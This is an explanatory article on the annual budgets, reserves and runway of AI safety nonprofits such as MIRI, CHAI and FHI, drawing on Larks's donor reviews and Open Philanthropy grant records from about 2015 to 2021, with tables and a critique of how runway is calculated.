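# Annual budgets, reserves and runway of AI safety nonprofits

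## How budgets, reserves and runway are measured

AI safety nonprofits are charities and university research centres that try to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. They are funded mostly by donations. An organisation's *budget* is what it plans to spend in a year, and its *spending* is what it actually spent. *Reserves* are cash in hand plus, in many accounts, grants that a funder has promised but not yet paid. *Runway* is reserves divided by the next year's budget, which is roughly the number of years the organisation could operate without new money.

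Six organisations come up most often. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2000 and based in Berkeley, California, spent most of its history on mathematical research into how a safe AI might reason. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell set up at the University of California, Berkeley in 2016, studies how machines can learn what people want. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Nick Bostrom's research centre at Oxford from 2005 to 2024, studied many threats to human survival besides AI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), founded in 2012, is a roughly similar centre at Cambridge. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett started the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a very small group spread over several places, in 2011. AI Impacts is also very small and works on questions such as when machines might match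 human abilities. MIRI administers its money.

### The Larks reviews

Much of what outsiders know about these groups' finances between 2016 and 2021 comes from a donor who writes under the name Larks. Each December in those years, Larks published a long comparison of AI safety organisations for people deciding where to give. Larks, who came from professional investing, modelled the comparisons on the work of stock analysts and of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities. Larks judged what each group had produced that year, mostly by reading its papers, and compared that with its budget. Larks also used runway to measure urgency, since a group with five months' money needs a donation sooner than one with five years' money.

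Larks worked from public information and emailed the organisations a few simple questions. Larks argued that inside information tends to favour one's friends and that readers can check most of what is public, but admitted that this approach missed whatever the groups discussed in private. That limitation matters more for finances than for research, because anyone can read a paper, while a cash balance sent by email depends on the organisation's word and on its own definition of cash. Larks also had friends at most of the groups, and in 2021 told readers to assume a conflict of interest over every organisation in the review.

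In the first review, Larks asked all the groups to publish a short yearly statement with three years of income and spending, a projection for the next year and a headcount. From 2019, Larks published similar figures in the reviews for most groups that answered: two years of spending, planned spending for the next year, cash and pledged funding, and a runway figure that Larks warned came from "a very naïve calculation".

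### The formula and its two versions

In 2021 Larks calculated runway like this:

runway = (cash + grants) / next year's budget

The 2018 version had an extra term:

runway = (cash + grants) / (next year's budget − committed annual funding)

If a funder has already agreed to pay part of next year's bills, that amount is subtracted from the budget because reserves only have to cover the rest. Including the same promise in reserves would count it twice.

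An invented charity has $1 million in the bank and a budget of $1 million a year. A funder has promised it $1.5 million more in three yearly payments of $500,000. The 2021 formula gives $2.5 million / $1 million, or 2.5 years. The 2018 formula, if "grants" includes promises, gives $2.5 million / $500,000, or 5 years. That is too long, because five years of work would cost $5 million and the charity will have only $2.5 million. The formula has counted the grant twice, once as money held and again as a reduction in yearly costs. With the unpaid promise left out of the numerator, the 2018 formula gives $1 million / $500,000, or 2 years. This answer is sensible and arguably more useful than 2.5, because the charity's account is empty at the end of the second year. The last $500,000 arrives in the third year and pays for half of that year's work.

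It is hard to tell whether Larks ever made the mistake. The 2018 runway for CHAI, about two years on a budget of around $3 million, included grants that funders had promised but not paid, so the numerator was the kind that risks this mistake. CHAI spent $2 million in 2019 and ended that year with about $4.65 million in cash and pledges. Without new gifts, it would have started the year with about $6.65 million, a little over two years of a $3 million budget, so Larks probably divided the total by the budget without subtracting anything. But CHAI may have started with less if it received new gifts during 2019, and Larks did not publish the components. This doubt applies only to the 2018 figures, because the runways in the 2019 review fit the simpler formula (GCRI's $310,000 over a $250,000 budget came out as 1.2 years).

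The denominator causes more trouble in practice because it is planned spending. In 2021, GCRI had about $600,000 and planned to spend $350,000 the next year, which gave it a runway of 1.7 years. At the end of 2018, AI Impacts had just over $400,000 and planned to spend about $360,000, which gave it a little over a year of runway. But it had spent only about $90,000 in 2018, on two part-time staff, and at that rate the same money would have lasted more than four years. The table compares these with two other cases, including one from Ought, a San Francisco nonprofit that studied how to break hard questions into pieces people can check.

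| Organisation and year | Cash and pledges | Next year's budget | That year's spending | Runway at budget | Runway at that year's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2018 | $400,000 | $360,000 | $90,000 | 1.1 years | 4.4 years |
| Ought, 2019 | $1,800,000 | $2,500,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.7 years | 1.8 years |
| GCRI, 2021 | $600,000 | $350,000 | $415,000 | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| AI Impacts, 2021 | $340,000 | $650,000 | $240,000 | 0.5 years | 1.4 years |

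Because this measure uses planned spending, it gives a shorter runway to groups that expect to grow and a longer one to groups that expect to shrink. In 2021 AI Impacts and GCRI each had about 17 months of runway at their current size, yet their official runways differ by a factor of more than three. Sometimes the plan is the better guide, as with AI Impacts, which did grow and spent about $316,000 in 2019. Ought grew more slowly than it intended. It spent $1.2 million in 2020, less than half its budget, so money that should have lasted under nine months was enough for eighteen. The pandemic held down spending at many groups that year, but I would still read any short runway based on a big planned expansion as partly a reflection of what the group hopes to do.

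### Where the measure breaks down

The formula works worst for university centres. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), an Oxford centre for philosophers and economists that opened in 2018, told Larks that "cash on hand" and "runway" meant little for it, because Oxford required it to have the money for a new employee's whole contract, four or five years, before hiring. If a post costs £70,000 a year, for example, a five-year contract requires £350,000 up front. Just after a round of hiring, such a centre can show several years of runway but be unable to hire anyone else. Larks counted this against giving to either GPI or FHI in 2018, because donors would pay now for research produced years later.

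CSER's difficulty was that its money came with end dates. It told Larks in 2019 that its funding would begin to decline in early 2021 and that all its current grants would end by mid-2024. No single number describes a position like that, in which income falls in steps and each step may cost somebody a job. The budget moved with the grants, too. In 2019 CSER planned to spend £880,000 in the 2020–21 academic year; a year later the plan for the same period was £1.2 million. (CSER's figures need care for a duller reason. Its spending for 2019–20 appears as £854,000 in the 2020 review and as $854,000 in the next one, almost certainly a slip of the currency sign.)

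Restricted funds, which a donor allows an organisation to spend only on a named purpose, make total reserves a misleading measure of runway even at an ordinary charity. Rethink Priorities, a research group that works on several causes, had about $5.48 million at the end of 2021, or 2.6 years of that year's spending. It estimated its runway at about 16 months because it could not use the restricted part to run its operations. For its work on the long-term future, which included AI, it had a tentative budget of $1.5 million to $4 million and around $400,000 in funds, enough for between five weeks and three months.

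Runway also depends on when a group reports its reserves, since many donors give in December. When Larks reviewed GCRI in 2018, it had about $280,000, of which $250,000 had just arrived from one gift. Against a target budget of about $500,000 a year, the gift raised its runway from about three weeks to nearly seven months. Other groups had sent in their numbers earlier in the season, and Larks wondered whether it was fair to count the donation.

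Some organisations gave no numbers. FHI, one of the largest groups in the field, did not answer Larks's questions about donations in 2018 or 2019. It said in 2020 that it could not share the information, and in 2021 it was under a university ban on fundraising. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers, asked Larks to take down its 2018 entry after publication, and Larks reluctantly did.

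US charities' figures can be checked against Form 990, a yearly tax return open to the public. It shows income, spending, assets, debts, senior staff pay, and how much of the charity's net worth is restricted. But the returns appear late. A charity whose financial year ends in December must file by mid-May, can extend that to mid-November without giving a reason, and may wait months more before the return appears online. A donor choosing in December 2021 might have found nothing newer than 2019. The form also contains no budget for the coming year, so it isn't enough to calculate runway. It can make income look erratic too, because US accounting rules generally count an unconditional three-year grant as income in the year the funder promises it. University centres such as CHAI, FHI and CSER have no Form 990 of their own.

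### How much is enough

Larks thought charities and donors want different things from reserves. A charity wants to know it can keep operating, which is reasonable if charities are expensive to create and a run of bad luck with donors could destroy a good one. A donor would rather the money pay for work now, at that charity or elsewhere, and leave next year's work to next year's donors. Larks also worried that a charity with large reserves might "go rogue" because it no longer had to convince anyone of its value.

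In 2018 Larks set the limit at one year of reserves and did not fully believe charities that said they needed more. One reader objected that a charity with twelve months' money and one fundraising drive a year comes close to bankruptcy every year, whereas eighteen months' money leaves half a year to recover from a bad drive. Larks replied that a charity with twelve months' money at the start of December could raise nothing and still reach the following December, when donors could rescue it. But Larks conceded that this left other December donors to fill the gap, and from 2019 the reviews used about eighteen months. Both limits assume that donors will still be there and willing to give when the charity next asks.

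The 2018 review also contained a more aggressive argument about what happens when donors insist on a shorter runway than a charity wants. Suppose a charity with a budget of $1 million wants two years of runway, but donors will fund only one. Donors let it hold $1 million, so the charity cuts its budget to $500,000 to make that last two years. Donors now think $500,000 is enough to hold, so the charity cuts to $250,000, and so on. If the charity wants *c* years and donors allow *d*, each round multiplies the budget by *d*/*c*, so the budget heads towards zero whenever *d* is smaller than *c*. Larks did not regard this as a disaster, because the money would go instead to groups that turned it into research sooner.

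The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes rather odd behaviour. The charity would have to keep cutting its work without ever relaxing its target, even as it shrank to nothing. All donors would have to judge it only by the ratio, since one large donor who likes its research could stop the spiral at any point. The groups that receive the money instead would also have to use it about as well as the charity, which is doubtful in a field where a few researchers may have skills that nobody else has. Larks left the argument out of the 2021 review.

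In 2018, MIRI had about a year and a half of expenses in reserve. Larks, who had given to it for many years, gave it nothing that year, mainly because it had stopped publishing most of its research, but also because of the size of its budget and reserves. MIRI (2025) sets a target of at least two years' reserves. MIRI expected to finish 2025 with $10 million, and its median budget for 2026 was $8 million. Two years' reserves would be $16 million, so it expected to be $6 million short. Its expected runway of 1.25 years would have failed Larks's 2018 test of need but passed the later one.

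The argument for holding two years of reserves is that they let MIRI hire people, start long-term projects and spend less time raising money. This assumes that good staff would hesitate to join a group with only a year's funding, that the money does more good in MIRI's reserves than it would if spent elsewhere, and that MIRI will keep choosing projects its donors would have wanted to fund. Large gifts in 2020 and 2021 let MIRI go six years without a fundraiser, and during that time it moved from technical research to policy work and public warnings about superintelligence. Reserves are meant to give MIRI the freedom to make such a change, but the change is also close to what a donor with Larks's worries would fear. When MIRI returned to donors, it wrote that it did not know how many of its past funders would support the new work.

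## 2015 to 2019: small budgets and the first large Open Philanthropy grants

MIRI and FHI did almost all the paid work on AI safety in 2014, and together spent $1.75 million on it. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that spending across the field rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme. Its 2017 figure of $10.5 million was a forecast and a very loose guess.

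These totals include companies. AI Impacts counted safety researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI at about $300,000 each, so a researcher who moved there from a nonprofit could raise the total considerably while doing the same work. For groups that also worked on other risks, AI Impacts estimated the share of the budget that went to AI. The numbers are good enough to show that the field roughly doubled each year from a very small base. MIRI accounted for half of the total in 2015 and about a quarter in 2016.

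Much of the growth in 2016 probably came from one gift. According to Nate Soares (2015), then MIRI's executive director, Elon Musk gave $10 million to a grants programme at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston charity. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and now called Coefficient Giving, added $1.2 million. FLI recommended about $7 million of grants in 2015. AI Impacts assumed that recipients spent 37% of their grants in 2016, or about $2.6 million, in a year when the whole field grew by $3.3 million. It also warned of a "funding cliff" in 2018, when those grants and some of FHI's money would run out. By then Open Philanthropy was making much larger grants.

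### What each organisation spent

MIRI began the period with fairly small donors. Its summer 2015 fundraiser, its largest up to then, raised $631,957 from 263 people, an average of about $2,400 each. The total was a little under two-fifths of MIRI's spending that year, when it had three researchers. Soares described what MIRI would do with various sums, up to $6 million, which would make it "a qualitatively different organization" with a second research team. MIRI spent $6 million in 2019.

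The table gives spending as Larks reported it, with a dash where Larks published no figure. CSER's financial years follow the academic calendar, so 2017–18 appears under 2018.

| Organisation | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1,650,000 | $1,750,000 | $1,900,000 | $3,750,000 | $6,000,000 |
| CHAI (opened 2016) | – | – | – | $1,450,000 | $2,000,000 |
| FHI | – | £1,100,000 | – | – | – |
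| CSER | – | – | $750,000 (budget) | £789,000 | £801,000 |
| Ought (founded 2018) | – | – | – | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| GCRI | $98,000 | $170,000 | $117,000 | $140,000 | $250,000 |
| AI Impacts | – | – | $60,000 (budget) | $90,000 | $316,000 |

Larks published each review in December, so the figures for the latest year are partly estimates. The error was small for MIRI, the one case that is easy to check. MIRI later put its 2016 spending at $1.73 million. The gaps in FHI's row are a bigger problem. FHI spent about $1.4 million in 2016, not far behind MIRI, and then asked Larks to leave it out of the 2017 review.

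MIRI's spending rose by 15% between 2015 and 2017, then more than tripled over the next two years. It had planned to increase spending slowly to between $3 million and $4 million a year and stay there, with 13 to 17 research staff. In December 2017 it announced that it would try several new lines of research and hire about ten more people over two years, mostly software engineers. It thought engineers would be easier to find than more mathematicians who could work independently, because the engineers would implement experiments that MIRI already wanted to run.

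At the smallest groups, spending could rise or fall with a single grant. GCRI spent less in 2017 than in 2016, apparently because its grants from the US Department of Homeland Security had ended. In 2019 it spent $250,000, the same amount as a gift it had received in December 2018. CSER was larger but not much more secure, and in 2017 it needed to raise new money to continue beyond 2019.

### Plans and results

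MIRI spent less than it planned through 2017 and more than it planned afterwards. It budgeted $1.83 million for 2016 and spent $1.73 million. In April 2017 it predicted spending $2.1 million to $2.5 million that year, but more researchers left than it expected, and it spent about $1.9 million. MIRI had also hoped to reach ten researchers within a year if its 2015 fundraiser passed a certain target. The fundraiser passed it, but MIRI had only seven researchers at the end of 2016.

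MIRI's forecasts then went from too high to too low. In December 2017 it forecast a budget of $2.8 million for 2018 and $3.5 million for 2019. It spent $3.75 million in 2018, more than it had forecast for 2019. In late 2018 it raised the 2019 estimate to $4.8 million, but it spent $6 million that year. The $4.8 million estimate excluded an office that MIRI was considering buying, so part of the 2019 overrun may be unrelated to research.

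The next table compares 2019 plans with 2019 spending. It adds the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a German and Swiss charity whose research arm studied how to prevent very bad outcomes from advanced AI.

| Organisation | Plan for 2019, as of late 2018 | Spent in 2019 | Spending as share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $4,800,000 | $6,000,000 | 125% |
| EAF | $925,000 | $1,125,000 | 122% |
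| Ought | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 100% |
| AI Impacts | $360,000 | $316,000 | 88% |
| CHAI | $3,000,000 | $2,000,000 | 67% |
| GCRI | $500,000 | $250,000 | 50% |

The six groups together planned to spend about $10.6 million and spent about $10.7 million. The totals were close because MIRI spent more than it had planned, while the other five spent about four-fifths of what they had planned.

GCRI and CHAI both fell well short, but probably for opposite reasons. GCRI's $500,000 was a goal that depended on raising $1.5 million for three years, enough to pay its three main people full time, and it did not have the money. CHAI began the year with about two years of expenses in reserve, so a lack of money is very unlikely to have been the obstacle. Slow hiring is a more likely cause, and AI Impacts had warned in 2017 that new university centres would spend slowly if they hired slowly. CHAI may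 also never have planned to spend $3 million, since that was a round figure Larks gave after looking at its accounts. More donations would probably have let GCRI do more in 2019, but at CHAI they might just have stayed in the reserves.

### Runway at the end of 2019

| Organisation | Cash and pledges | Budget for 2020 | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | $4,650,000 | $2,150,000 | 2.2 years |
| MIRI | $9,350,000 | $6,800,000 | 1.4 years |
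| EAF | $1,430,000 | $995,000 | 1.4 years |
| GCRI | $310,000 | $250,000 | 1.2 years |
| AI Impacts | $270,000 | $325,000 | 0.8 years |
| Ought | $1,800,000 | $2,500,000 | 0.7 years |

MIRI held more than half of the money in this table. Its reserves were more than five times its spending in 2015, but they would have lasted less than a year and a half. In 2015 it had set its fundraising targets to keep twelve months' runway, and in December 2017 it raised that to eighteen months because it had grown. At the time, it expected its reserves and the next payment from Open Philanthropy to leave it with nine months' runway at the start of 2019. It had about eighteen months instead, partly because its 2017 fundraiser passed the highest target of $1.25 million. During 2019 its reserves roughly kept up with its budget, so its runway barely changed.

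Only CHAI had more than the eighteen months of reserves that Larks thought reasonable by then. This made a donation less urgent, but Larks planned to give to CHAI anyway because there were few other places where an individual could fund technical safety research.

### Open Philanthropy's first grants

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI, of $500,000, in August 2016. Good Ventures, the foundation that Moskovitz and Tuna set up, mentions "strong reservations" about MIRI's research in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*. Open Philanthropy was not convinced that MIRI's approach was more valuable than others and had trouble judging the technical quality of the work. It had also made few grants in the field, so it worried that a large one would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended.

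CHAI opened in the same month with more than $5 million from Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and other funders. The two grants fit the two aims in Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, which were to create more room for technical safety research in universities and to support existing organisations that had work ready to go.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives two reasons for the change of mind. First, a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone so well qualified who was so enthusiastic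 about MIRI. Second, it had made several other grants in the field, so it worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI above everyone else.

This gave one reviewer's opinion a lot of weight, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it would not normally make such a grant to a lab on that basis alone. Its advisers' views, taken together, still left it sceptical that MIRI's research was valuable, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. A funder can reasonably support research that it thinks will probably not succeed, but this left MIRI depending on a supporter that doubted its work.

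The grant was meant to provide $1.25 million a year from 2018 to 2020. That equals 66% of MIRI's spending in 2017, the year before the grant period, 33% in 2018 and 21% in 2019. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that $1.25 million was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend in each year of the grant. That estimate implied $7.5 million over three years, but MIRI spent $9.75 million in the first two.

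In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years, and this time a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. If half of this paid for work in 2019, Open Philanthropy covered about 43% of MIRI's spending that year, about twice the share obtained by counting only the 2017 grant. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which was then helping the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn give away money, gave MIRI $600,000 at around the same time. Together, the two funders provided roughly half of MIRI's spending.

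FHI received far more in 2018, when Open Philanthropy awarded it $13.4 million over three years, largely for AI safety. That is about $4.5 million a year, more than three times FHI's total spending in 2016 and more than MIRI's total spending in 2018. In 2019 Open Philanthropy launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, with $55 million, enough to fund MIRI for nine years at its 2019 rate of spending.

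### Paying for half

Open Philanthropy intended the 2017 grant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI first had to show that it could raise the other half elsewhere. MIRI reported that Open Philanthropy might later give more if MIRI could use the money well and other donors gave enough to keep Open Philanthropy's share at or below half.

One reason for this policy was that a charity with a single large funder may collapse if the funder loses interest. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, later gave another reason in an interview, saying that such a charity is afraid of annoying its funder, has built no other base of support, and becomes hard to have an honest relationship with. The funder also considered how other donors would react. Coefficient Giving's *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs Later 2016 Update* (2016), which is mainly about global health charities, argues that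 if a large funder gets a reputation for filling every gap, other donors will learn to avoid the causes it likes. US tax law also discourages reliance on one funder, since a charity that gets nearly all its money from one source can lose its public charity status.

Open Philanthropy never treated half of a charity's budget as a firm limit. Karnofsky said that it was merely nervous about going above half, did so for many organisations and sometimes paid 95%. In some cases it estimated what share of the money available for a given kind of work it controlled, and paid that share of the charity's needs, which was often nearer two-thirds than half. Open Philanthropy also gave AI Impacts $100,000 over two years. If spread evenly, the $50,000 a year would have been more than half of what AI Impacts spent in 2018. FHI would have needed to spend about $9 million a year, more than six times its 2016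 spending, for the 2018 grant to cover only half.

Larks thought the policy was a mistake because a good project could miss out on money if no other donors filled the gap. Even if they did, the charity would have to spend money finding them, and they would have to spend time deciding whether it deserved support, which Open Philanthropy had already done. Larks also criticized *matching*, in which a funder promises to add money in proportion to what others give. Some charities argued that Open Philanthropy's policy in effect doubled every outside donation, but Larks considered matching offers for a particular charity somewhat dishonest.

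The claim about doubling is weak in MIRI's case. The 2017 grant was a fixed sum, so once MIRI had met the condition, an extra $1,000 from another donor added nothing to it. That donation would have brought in another $1,000 if the funder had always paid exactly half. Outside donations could still help to justify a later increase, and perhaps they did in 2019, but that depended on a committee's judgement rather than an automatic match. Karnofsky thought that outside donations had some multiplying effect, but less than one to one.

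Larks's worst case did not happen at MIRI either, which raised enough money from others to spend far more than its conservative estimate. It still had to run a fundraiser, a drawback Larks expected even when things go well. But MIRI is a poor test of the policy because it already had loyal donors when Open Philanthropy arrived. A new organisation without such donors would find it harder to raise the second half, and if it failed, it might be missing from any table of budgets.

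Hoffman's *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* raised a more general difficulty. If a funder's money does more good per dollar as the funder gets bigger, Open Philanthropy should hand its grantmaking to more established organisations where they exist. If each extra dollar does less good instead, smaller donors with equally good judgement will do more good with their last dollar than Open Philanthropy does with its own. The second case favours giving other people money to distribute. Open Philanthropy did some of this in 2018, when it gave the researcher Carl Shulman $5 million to pass on to projects of his choice.

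## 2020 and 2021: cryptocurrency gifts and longer runways

In 2020 and 2021, AI safety nonprofits added to their reserves much faster than they increased their spending. MIRI, CHAI, Ought, GCRI and AI Impacts together held about $16.4 million at the end of 2019, $21.2 million at the end of 2020 and $45.7 million at the end of 2021. They spent a combined $11 million or so in each of 2020 and 2021. Their collective runway was 1.4 years at the end of 2019, 2.0 years at the end of 2020 and 4.3 years at the end of 2021.

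MIRI and CHAI account for almost all of the increase in 2021. The other three groups' reserves rose from $3.9 million to $4.7 million, but they planned to spend about 50% more the following year, so their combined runway fell from 1.9 years to 1.6.

### Runway at the end of 2020

The figures below come from Larks's 2020 review. They include figures for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), formerly EAF's research arm.

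| Organisation | Spent in 2020 | Budget for 2021 | Cash and pledges | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ought | $1,200,000 | $1,400,000 | $3,100,000 | 2.2 years |
| MIRI | $7,500,000 | $6,500,000 | $13,380,000 | 2.1 years |
| CHAI | $1,650,000 | $2,200,000 | $3,892,000 | 1.8 years |
| GCRI | $300,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 | 1.5 years |
| BERI | $3,120,000 | $2,500,000 | $2,400,000 | 1.0 years |
| AI Impacts | $300,000 | $200,000 | $190,000 | 0.95 years |
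| CLR | $1,100,000 | $1,800,000 | $950,000 | 0.6 years |

CLR's $950,000 in reserves would cover only 0.53 years of its budget, slightly less than the runway Larks lists. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, in Switzerland, had agreed to fund 15% of CLR's costs. Subtracting that share from the budget gives 0.62 years, so Larks probably used the 2018 formula here.

Some of the reserves were money that groups had been unable to spend during the pandemic. CHAI spent about a fifth less in 2020 than it had planned, and GPI spent £850,000 of a planned £1.4 million. Ought's runway rose from 0.7 years to 2.2 because its reserves grew by $1.3 million and it cut its planned budget from $2.5 million to $1.4 million. With the old budget, its runway would have been 1.2 years.

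MIRI spent $7.5 million in 2020, against a plan of $6.8 million. It had paid for quarantined places outside Berkeley where its researchers could live and work together. MIRI (2024) later put the 2020 figure at $7.7 million, its highest annual spending between 2019 and 2023.

### Runway at the end of 2021

Three newer organisations appear in the next table. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which had just left FHI, studies how governments and companies should manage AI. Lightcone Infrastructure runs the online forum LessWrong and provides offices and events for people working on long-term risks. AI Safety Support coaches people trying to enter the field.

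| Organisation | Spent in 2021 | Budget for 2022 | Cash and pledges | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | $1,250,000 | $1,750,000 | $11,000,000 | 6.2 years |
| MIRI | about $7,500,000 | $6,000,000 | $30,000,000 | 5.2 years |
| GovAI | – | – | $3,500,000 | 2 to 3 years |
| Ought | $1,400,000 | $2,000,000 | $3,800,000 | 1.9 years |
| GCRI | $415,000 | $350,000 | $600,000 | 1.7 years |
| BERI | $2,300,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,400,000 | 1.2 years |
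| Lightcone | $1,300,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,900,000 | about 1 year |
| AI Safety Support | $170,000 | $650,000 | $440,000 | 0.7 years |
| AI Impacts | $240,000 | $650,000 | $340,000 | 0.5 years |

The rounded figures give 5.0 years for MIRI and 6.3 for CHAI, so Larks presumably divided more exact numbers.

Five of the nine groups already had more than the eighteen months of runway that Larks thought reasonable. The three with the shortest runways all planned to grow quickly. AI Impacts had $150,000 more than a year earlier, but its runway fell by almost half. Lightcone's spending had risen from $500,000 in 2020 to $1.3 million, partly because it had started paying salaries that were about 30% below market rates but still unusually generous compared with those of its peers.

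Individual donors had fewer obvious places to give in December 2021. MIRI held no fundraiser, and GovAI was not looking for donations. Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, two technical groups that were new that year, were not looking for donations either. Redwood did not expect more money to produce much more research. Many of the groups whose research Larks most admired were companies or already had enough money, and others disclosed too little for Larks to evaluate. Larks gave to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which pools individual donors' money and makes many grants to single researchers.

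### MIRI's cryptocurrency gifts

Most of MIRI's new money came from two people. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave it 3,001 MKR, tokens that let their holders vote on how the digital currency project MakerDAO is run. MIRI sold them for $15,592,829. In May 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, unexpectedly gave 1,050 ether worth $4,378,159. Both had donated to MIRI before. The investor gave $1.01 million in 2017, and Buterin's earlier gifts totaled more than $1 million.

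Without these gifts, which came to almost $20 million, MIRI would have ended 2021 with about $10 million. That would have covered 1.7 years at its 2022 budget, a shorter runway than it had a year earlier.

A smaller budget also lengthened MIRI's runway. At its 2021 rate of spending, its $30 million would have lasted four years instead of five. In December 2020 MIRI had announced that the research it began in 2017 had been disappointing, and most of the engineers it had hired left. It received its two largest individual gifts within six months of deciding that this research, its main programme, had not worked.

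The investor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of the MKR money each year from 2021 to 2024, with the remaining $5.6 million available in 2025. MIRI compared this to a multi-year grant. If it spent the full allowance in 2021, about $13.1 million of its $30 million was still restricted at the end of that year, and it could spend the other $16.9 million freely.

The restriction did not affect MIRI's runway on a budget of $6 million, because MIRI needed only $3.5 million a year on top of the allowance. It would have mattered if MIRI had wanted to expand. On a budget of $10 million, the usual formula gives three years of runway, but MIRI would have had only $4.4 million available in the third year.

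The gifts also changed whom MIRI depended on. In 2020 it spent $7.5 million and its reserves still rose by about $4 million, so it must have taken in about $11.5 million, including pledges. Open Philanthropy granted about $7.7 million of this, or two-thirds, well above the half it had aimed for in 2017. The same calculation gives about $24 million for 2021, of which the two cryptocurrency donors provided more than four-fifths.

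### CHAI's five-year grant

CHAI's long runway came from a single grant, and slow spending extended it. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records an Open Philanthropy grant of $11,955,246 over five years, made in January 2021 to expand CHAI's research and student training. This is more than the $11 million CHAI had in total at the end of the year. Because pledges count as reserves, a five-year grant could add years to a group's runway as soon as the funder promised it.

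The grant was worth about $2.4 million a year, more than CHAI had spent in any of the previous three years. But CHAI spent only $1.25 million of its $2.2 million budget in 2021 because of the pandemic. If it had spent its full budget and planned to spend the same in 2022, it would have had about $10 million, or 4.6 years of runway.

These figures don't quite add up. CHAI started 2021 with $3.9 million, so adding the grant and subtracting the year's spending gives about $14.6 million, not $11 million. CHAI may have counted part of the grant at the end of 2020, or left some of it out in 2021. Good Ventures also updated the grant amount in April 2024, so the original award may have been different.

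### Open Philanthropy's share

Larks estimated that Open Philanthropy gave $68.5 million to AI work in 2021, up from about $19 million in 2020. Of the 2021 total, $47 million went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown think tank Open Philanthropy had launched two years earlier, and $12 million went to CHAI. Other recipients shared the remaining $9.5 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, gave about $13.8 million to AI work. The LTFF made $4.96 million of grants, about two-thirds of which ($3.3 million) went to AI. Open Philanthropy gave about 80% of the three funders' total.

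This figure depends heavily on whether it includes CSET. Most of CSET's money came from one August grant, which Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* puts at $38.92 million over three years. CSET put it at $42 million, enough to last through 2025. Larks thought CSET worked mainly on near-term AI issues, so a donor interested in preventing catastrophe might reasonably leave it out.

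| What the total includes | Open Philanthropy | Other funders | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI grants from the three funders | $68.5 million | $17.1 million | 80% |
| The same without CSET | $21.5 million | $17.1 million | 56% |
| Without CSET, and with one year of CHAI's grant | $11.9 million | $17.1 million | 41% |
| Without CSET, and with MIRI's two cryptocurrency gifts | $21.5 million | $37.0 million | 37% |

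The three-funder total omits gifts that individuals made directly, money from governments and universities, and what companies spent on their own safety teams. Adding just the two gifts to MIRI lowers Open Philanthropy's share from 56% to 37%. Buterin also gave FLI cryptocurrency worth about $25 million at the time, though FLI works on nuclear and biological risks as well as AI.

Some money may be counted twice, because SFF gave the LTFF $2.1 million, which the LTFF could then grant to others. If SFF's AI total includes that donation, removing the overlap would raise Open Philanthropy's share by one or two percentage points.

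Timing matters more, because the first two rows include all of CHAI's five-year grant in 2021. Counting only one year of it reduces the share to 41%, although a full yearly account would also include payments from older grants. Open Philanthropy was clearly the largest funder, but for groups other than CSET, a share between a third and just over half is more realistic than four-fifths.

### Who could evaluate the largest funder

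Larks worried that Open Philanthropy's size made it hard for anyone to evaluate it independently, because almost everyone qualified to do so had received its money or might want to. Larks was talking about effective altruism as a whole, the movement for doing as much good as possible, which supplied much of AI safety's money and staff.

A researcher who hopes for a grant has a reason to keep quiet even if the funder supplies only a third of the field's money. Other funders were not fully separate from Open Philanthropy, since the LTFF's managers could now take pay that came from one of its grants. Larks also disclosed in 2020 that his wife had done contract work for Open Philanthropy.

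Larks criticised it anyway. In the 2021 review, Larks found that more than half of the students in the first two classes of Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship seemed to have published nothing relevant to AI safety in three years. But Larks had a job outside the field, which probably made criticism less risky than for someone whose next salary might depend on a grant.

### FHI's closure

FHI is missing from both runway tables because it shared no figures. In 2021 Larks guessed that FHI's budget was fairly large. Oxford had banned FHI from fundraising, and Larks did not know why. Larks understood that FHI had enough money to last until the ban ended, which FHI expected to happen in the new year.

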